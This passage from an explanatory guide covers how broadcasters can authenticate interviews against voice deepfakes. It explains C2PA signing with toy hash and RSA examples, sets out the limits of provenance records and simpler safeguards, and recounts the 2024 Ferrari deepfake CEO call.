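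The opposite complaint is that these laws do too little. They work best against identifiable companies, whereas an anonymous forger can ignore a labelling duty and use a model without safeguards. A lawsuit can also take years when victims may need an answer within hours.

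## Signing an interview when it is recorded: the C2PA standard

A broadcaster can collect evidence that an interview is genuine before anybody disputes it. One way is to have the recorder digitally sign the file, so that anyone can later check whether it has changed. The main open standard for this is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the coalition draws on earlier projects by Adobe, the BBC and Microsoft.

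### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A hash is a short number that software calculates from a file. In a toy version, the software multiplies each number in the recording by its position, adds up the results and keeps the remainder after dividing by 11. If the whole recording is 2, 5, 1, the total is

(1 × 2) + (2 × 5) + (3 × 1) = 15

and the hash is 4. If an editor changes the 5 to a 6, the hash becomes 6. If the editor swaps the first two numbers, it becomes 1, so the hash reveals a moved passage as well as a changed one.

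The toy hash has only 11 possible values, so a forger could easily find another recording that also hashes to 4. SHA-256, a standard hash that appears in C2PA's examples, has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, a number with 78 digits. Nobody has published a practical way to make two files with the same SHA-256 hash.

A hash alone doesn't stop a forger who alters the file and calculates a new one. The recorder therefore signs the hash with a private key, a secret number stored in the device, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. In RSA, a well-known signature method, a toy private key might be 7 and the public key 3, both used with the number 33. To sign the hash 4, the recorder calculates

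4⁷ = 16,384

and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33, which is 16. That is the signature. A checker calculates

16³ = 4,096

and again takes the remainder after dividing by 33. It is 4, which matches the hash. If somebody has altered the recording so that its hash is 6, the signature still gives 4, and the mismatch reveals the change. A forger would need the private key to sign the altered version. They could work out a key this small from the public numbers, but real RSA keys have hundreds of digits.

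The checker also needs to know whose key it is. A certificate is a statement, signed by a company called a certificate authority, that a public key belongs to a particular organisation or product. Web browsers use the same kind of certificate to confirm that a site belongs to a bank. C2PA keeps a list of the authorities it trusts and runs a programme that tests whether products follow its rules (C2PA, 2025).

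### How C2PA binds a record to a file

C2PA (2026) defines the format of the signed record in version 2.3 of its specification, dated 5 January; version 2.4 has since followed. The record is called a manifest and appears to users as a Content Credential. It contains statements about the file, such as which device made it and what an editor did to it. Another part, the claim, lists these statements with a hash of each, and the device or program signs the claim. If any statement is changed afterwards, it no longer matches its hash.

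Every standard record must include a hash of the file. The record usually sits inside the file, so the software has to leave some bytes out of the calculation. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) criticises this arrangement because the standard does not promise to detect changes to the bytes left out. The specification tells developers to include ordinary metadata in the hash where possible, and to make sure changes to the excluded bytes cannot affect how a program interprets the file. In a properly made recording, the hash should therefore cover all the sound, but it may not cover a date in an ordinary metadata field.

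The signer vouches for only part of the record. The specification keeps a separate list for information that a person typed in, and does not attribute that list to the signer. If a reporter enters "Ruth Hallam, engineer" on the recorder, the signature protects those words from later changes, but the recorder's maker has not confirmed that Hallam was in the room. An additional format, *Identity Assertion*, lets a named person sign their own statement about the file. The reporter could use it to state that they conducted the interview, and Hallam could add her own statement.

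The specification covers sound as well as pictures, including common audio formats such as WAV, MP3 and Ogg Vorbis. It also has a method for signing live video in segments, so a station can sign a live interview without waiting for it to end.

### One interview at four stages

Suppose a station records an interview with Hallam on a device that supports C2PA. When the reporter presses stop, the recorder hashes and signs the file. It also sends the signature to a time-stamping service, an outside organisation that adds the time and signs the result. Anyone with the file can then confirm that it has not changed since the recorder signed it, and that it existed by the time on the stamp.

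When an editor cuts the forty-minute interview to six minutes, the recorder's hash no longer matches the file, so the editing program makes a new record. It names the original file as the "parent", copies in the recorder's record, lists the edits and signs the result. According to C2PA's guidance for developers, each standard record must state whether the program created the file or opened it for editing.

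A listener can check the new hash against the six-minute file, but needs the forty-minute file to check the old one. Suppose the editor has moved Hallam's "Of course, I never thought twice about it" to follow the question about signing the inspection report unread. Every signature could still be valid, and the record would correctly show that somebody had edited the interview. If the station later releases the original, anyone can hash it, confirm that it is the file the recorder signed, and hear which question she was answering.

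If the editor pastes in a synthetic sentence from another file, the program should list that file as a component, but it can do so only if it detects the paste. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out that checking a signature cannot reveal events that nobody recorded.

The station signs the six-minute version and publishes it on its website. A stranger who has never heard of the reporter can confirm that the station vouches for this file, and a forger who puts the station's logo on a fake cannot sign it as the station. Somebody then reposts the interview on a social network that discards the record. The sound may be unchanged, but a listener has nothing to check until they find the station's copy.

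The table shows how far the record answers each of the four authentication questions.

| Stage | Speaker | Words | Integrity | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forty-minute original | No | No | Yes, since signing | Device and latest possible date |
| Six-minute cut | No | No | Yes, since the edit | The fact of editing and the claimed parent |
| Published version | Only on the station's word | Only on the station's word | Yes, since publication | The publisher's identity; the rest on its word |
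| Repost without a record | No | No | No | No |

### What a valid signature leaves open

A recorder signs whatever sound reaches its microphone. If someone plays Hallam's cloned voice through a loudspeaker, the signature will be just as valid as if she had been there. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers raised the equivalent problem with a signing camera, which can photograph a screen. A signature also doesn't show that Hallam was telling the truth.

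C2PA's 2025 paper explains that the records don't show whether the information in them is true, only whether it is intact and comes from a trusted signer. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* criticises promotional material and some of the standard's advocates for implying more. A "verified" badge would probably encourage listeners to make the same mistake.

A thief who obtains a station's private key can sign a fake in its name. The certificate authority can then revoke the certificate, and time-stamps help separate old recordings from new fakes. Suppose a thief copies the key on 10 March and the authority revokes the certificate on 20 March. An interview time-stamped on 3 March remains valid because it was signed before the theft. A recording without a time-stamp stops being valid, even if it is genuine. A fake that the thief signed and time-stamped on 15 March might still pass, depending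 on the revocation date the authority gives. The station should therefore also publish a list of its genuine interviews.

A forger who can get a device to sign something false may not need to steal the key. *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026) presented an AI-generated picture that passed a public C2PA check as an unedited photograph from Google's Pixel Camera app, which had the highest security rating the C2PA programme then defined. This is strong evidence against treating a device's signature as conclusive, although most people who want to smear a colleague will not go to such trouble.

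Apple (2026) responded to weaknesses in C2PA by building a separate system for the iPhone 18 Pro, in which the camera sensor signs a photograph before the phone's other software can alter it. Apple can also revoke a fraudulent picture without exposing the photographer. Apple's account covers photographs, so an interviewer can't rely on the system for sound.

### Sources who need anonymity

A provenance record can endanger the person who made the recording. Masnick (2026) describes a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS, in which a documentary filmmaker uses C2PA software because her distributors require it. During installation she gives her name, email address and country. Later she captures evidence of corporate wrongdoing and wants to pass it to investigative reporters anonymously, but the record might identify her.

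C2PA lets an editor remove some statements, such as a location, when making a new version of a file. The new record must show that something was removed, and the editor cannot remove the list of actions or the hash. Removing a statement hides it from the public but not from someone who obtains the original. It is safer for the source to leave identifying details out of the record from the start, meet a reporter privately and let the newsroom sign the published version in its own name. Listeners then have to trust the newsroom's judgement, as they already do with an anonymous quotation.

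With Apple's system, by contrast, an outsider cannot tell whether two signed photographs came from the same phone. In *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, Gregory (2026) praises the system for separating trust in an image from the photographer's identity. Gregory works for WITNESS and was involved in C2PA's own study of possible harms. A similar design for audio recorders would help whistleblowers, who often have sound but no pictures.

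### Archives that nobody signed

Almost every interview in existence predates these tools. C2PA allows an organisation to add a record to a file at any time, so a station can sign a 1994 interview today. The signature shows that the station vouches for the file and that the file has not changed since the station signed it. It is not evidence that the interview took place in 1994.

For that, a checker needs the tape, the broadcast log, a contemporary newspaper article or a copy in another archive. An archive still has good reason to sign and time-stamp its holdings soon, because a stamp from December 2026 would rule out any forgery made with software that appears in 2027 or later. The upload date on YouTube similarly helped to authenticate Elon Musk's remarks at the 2016 Code Conference.

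### Current support and what survives publication

C2PA (2026) announced in February that more than 6,000 members and affiliates had live applications of Content Credentials. This count of organisations doesn't show how many of the recordings people hear have Content Credentials attached.

Support is most advanced for pictures. Leica's M11-P became the first consumer camera with C2PA in October 2023, and Google has built the standard into its Pixel phones. Adobe's editing software attaches C2PA records, and Gregory names OpenAI and TikTok among the standard's other users. In October 2026, Government Communications' *Content Credentials* announced a British government trial of the standard on some of the government's own material. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* mentions cameras, editing software, image generators, browsers and platforms, but not dedicated audio recorders.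 A radio reporter would therefore probably have to sign the file on a computer after recording, which leaves time for somebody to alter it first.

Newsrooms also have trouble delivering provenance records. Kodera (小寺, 2026), covering a Tokyo conference on provenance for the Japanese news site ITmedia, reports that Japanese broadcasters cannot carry the records in their signals. A viewer might be able to check an interview on the station's website but not on television.

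Records often disappear online too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a survey from October 2026, states that screenshots, re-encoding and "most upload paths" strip them. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* agrees that a screenshot or a conversion to another format may remove a record. Neither statement is specific to audio or supported by measured survival rates. In Buchanan's experiment, however, YouTube displayed the label "captured with a camera" on a test video. The label was false, but it shows that at least one large platform can pass on some provenance information to viewers. A newsroom can test the platforms it uses by uploading a signed clip to each one, downloading it again and checking what remains of the record.

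C2PA's main remedy for a lost record is to store a copy of it online and link the sound to that copy. The link can be a fingerprint, which is calculated from the sound so that near-identical recordings match, or a watermark, which here points to the record instead of marking synthetic speech. Either can survive changes that would break an ordinary hash, so a match does not prove that the recording is unaltered. A repost of Hallam's interview with one altered sentence might still lead to the station's record, so the listener should play the station's version and not just look for the station's name.

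With so few records surviving, a missing one is almost no evidence of a fake. Suppose a checker receives 100 genuine recordings and 100 fakes, and only five of the genuine ones still have a record. The chance that an unsigned recording is fake is

100 / (100 + 95) = 51%

compared with 50% before the check. A politician who dismisses a genuine interview because it has no Content Credential is therefore making a very weak argument.

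### Simpler measures

A station can do a good deal without C2PA.

| Measure | Most useful for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the full original | Words, integrity and context | A dishonest station controls it |
| A copy held by the interviewee | Integrity and context | The interviewee may lose it or refuse to share it |
| Two independent recorders | Integrity | One person may control both |
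| A trusted time-stamp | The latest possible date | It does not show how old the sound is |
| Confirmation through a known channel | Speaker and words | The person may lie or misremember |

Keeping the original should come first because the other measures are much less useful without it. Cost is no excuse. Forty minutes of uncompressed speech in one channel, at 48,000 numbers per second and two bytes each, takes

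48,000 × 2 × 2,400 = 230,400,000 bytes

or about 230 megabytes, which fits on the cheapest memory stick. The station should store the file exactly as the recorder made it, since SWGDE does not regard a converted copy as the original.

Giving Hallam a copy when the interview ends guards against forgery by the interviewer. She can play the real exchange if the station moves her answer, and the station can ask her to produce her copy if she later denies saying something. The reporter can also email her the file's 64-character SHA-256 hash, creating a dated record that neither of them entirely controls.

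A second recorder makes insertions harder to hide. Two recorders whose clocks differ by 20 parts per million drift apart by only 0.048 seconds over forty minutes. Inserting a three-second sentence into one file would put everything after it three seconds out of step with the other. A forger could instead replace a sentence with one of the same length, but the words would then differ between the recordings. To hide either edit, the forger would have to alter both files convincingly, even though the microphones were in different parts of the room.

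A time-stamp shows that a file existed by a certain moment, but the sound could be years older. Apple's camera system also establishes the earliest time a photograph could have been taken. The phone collects a signed time token every 15 minutes on average, attaches the latest one to the photograph, and requests another afterwards. An interviewer can get a rough equivalent by discussing that morning's news with the guest and having the file time-stamped the same day. This rules out an old recording, but a forger could still generate a fake in the hours between the news and the time-stamp.

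The quickest check is often for the station to ring Hallam on a number it already had and ask whether she gave the interview and said the disputed words. If she confirms an embarrassing remark, that is much better evidence than a denial, because she has little reason to accept blame for something she never said.

For a small station worried about a dispute with a guest, the original recording and the guest's copy are probably more useful than a signing recorder. C2PA's advantage is that a stranger can check the published file without asking the station or Hallam for anything.

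### Remote interviews and the Ferrari call

In a remote interview, the station can sign only the sound it receives over the connection, so it needs another way to establish who is at the other end. In a 2024 case, a simple question helped do this.

In July 2024, a Ferrari executive received a call from a man who sounded like the company's chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. According to ITPro Today's *Ferrari Narrowly Dodges Deepfake Scam Simulating Deal-Hungry CEO*, the caller said he was using a different mobile number because he needed to discuss something confidential. He described a deal that might run into difficulties involving China and required a currency hedge, a transaction that protects against exchange-rate changes. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Ferrari Hit the Brakes on a Deepfake CEO* adds that the voice had Vigna's southern Italian accent.

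The executive noticed that the intonation sounded slightly mechanical. "Sorry, Benedetto, but I need to identify you," he said, and asked for the title of a book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier. The call ended abruptly. Fortune (2024) reports that Ferrari opened an internal investigation but declined to comment. Although the account comes from unnamed people, it is good evidence that the question exposed an impostor, but weaker evidence of how the impostor produced the voice.

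The question worked because it did not depend on how the caller sounded. The Personal Imitation Game banned similar questions because they would have made impostors too easy to catch. But the answer must be hard to find. Asking for Vigna's date of birth would have been useless, and asking for the book's title might have been too if he had recommended it in an email that the caller could read.

Real people also forget things. Suppose the genuine person would answer correctly 90% of the time and an impostor 5% of the time. If the odds were even beforehand, a correct answer reduces the chance of an impostor to

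5 / (5 + 90) = 5%

while a wrong one raises it to

95 / (95 + 10) = 90%

A wrong answer is a good reason to end the call and ring back on a known number, but one in ten genuine guests would also get the answer wrong.

An interviewer should ask such a question without warning, and ask another later in a long conversation, because the right person could answer the first and then hand over to somebody using a clone. The station should keep the exchange in the full recording so that someone can check it later, but leave it out of the published version, since anyone who hears the answer could use it in a later impersonation.
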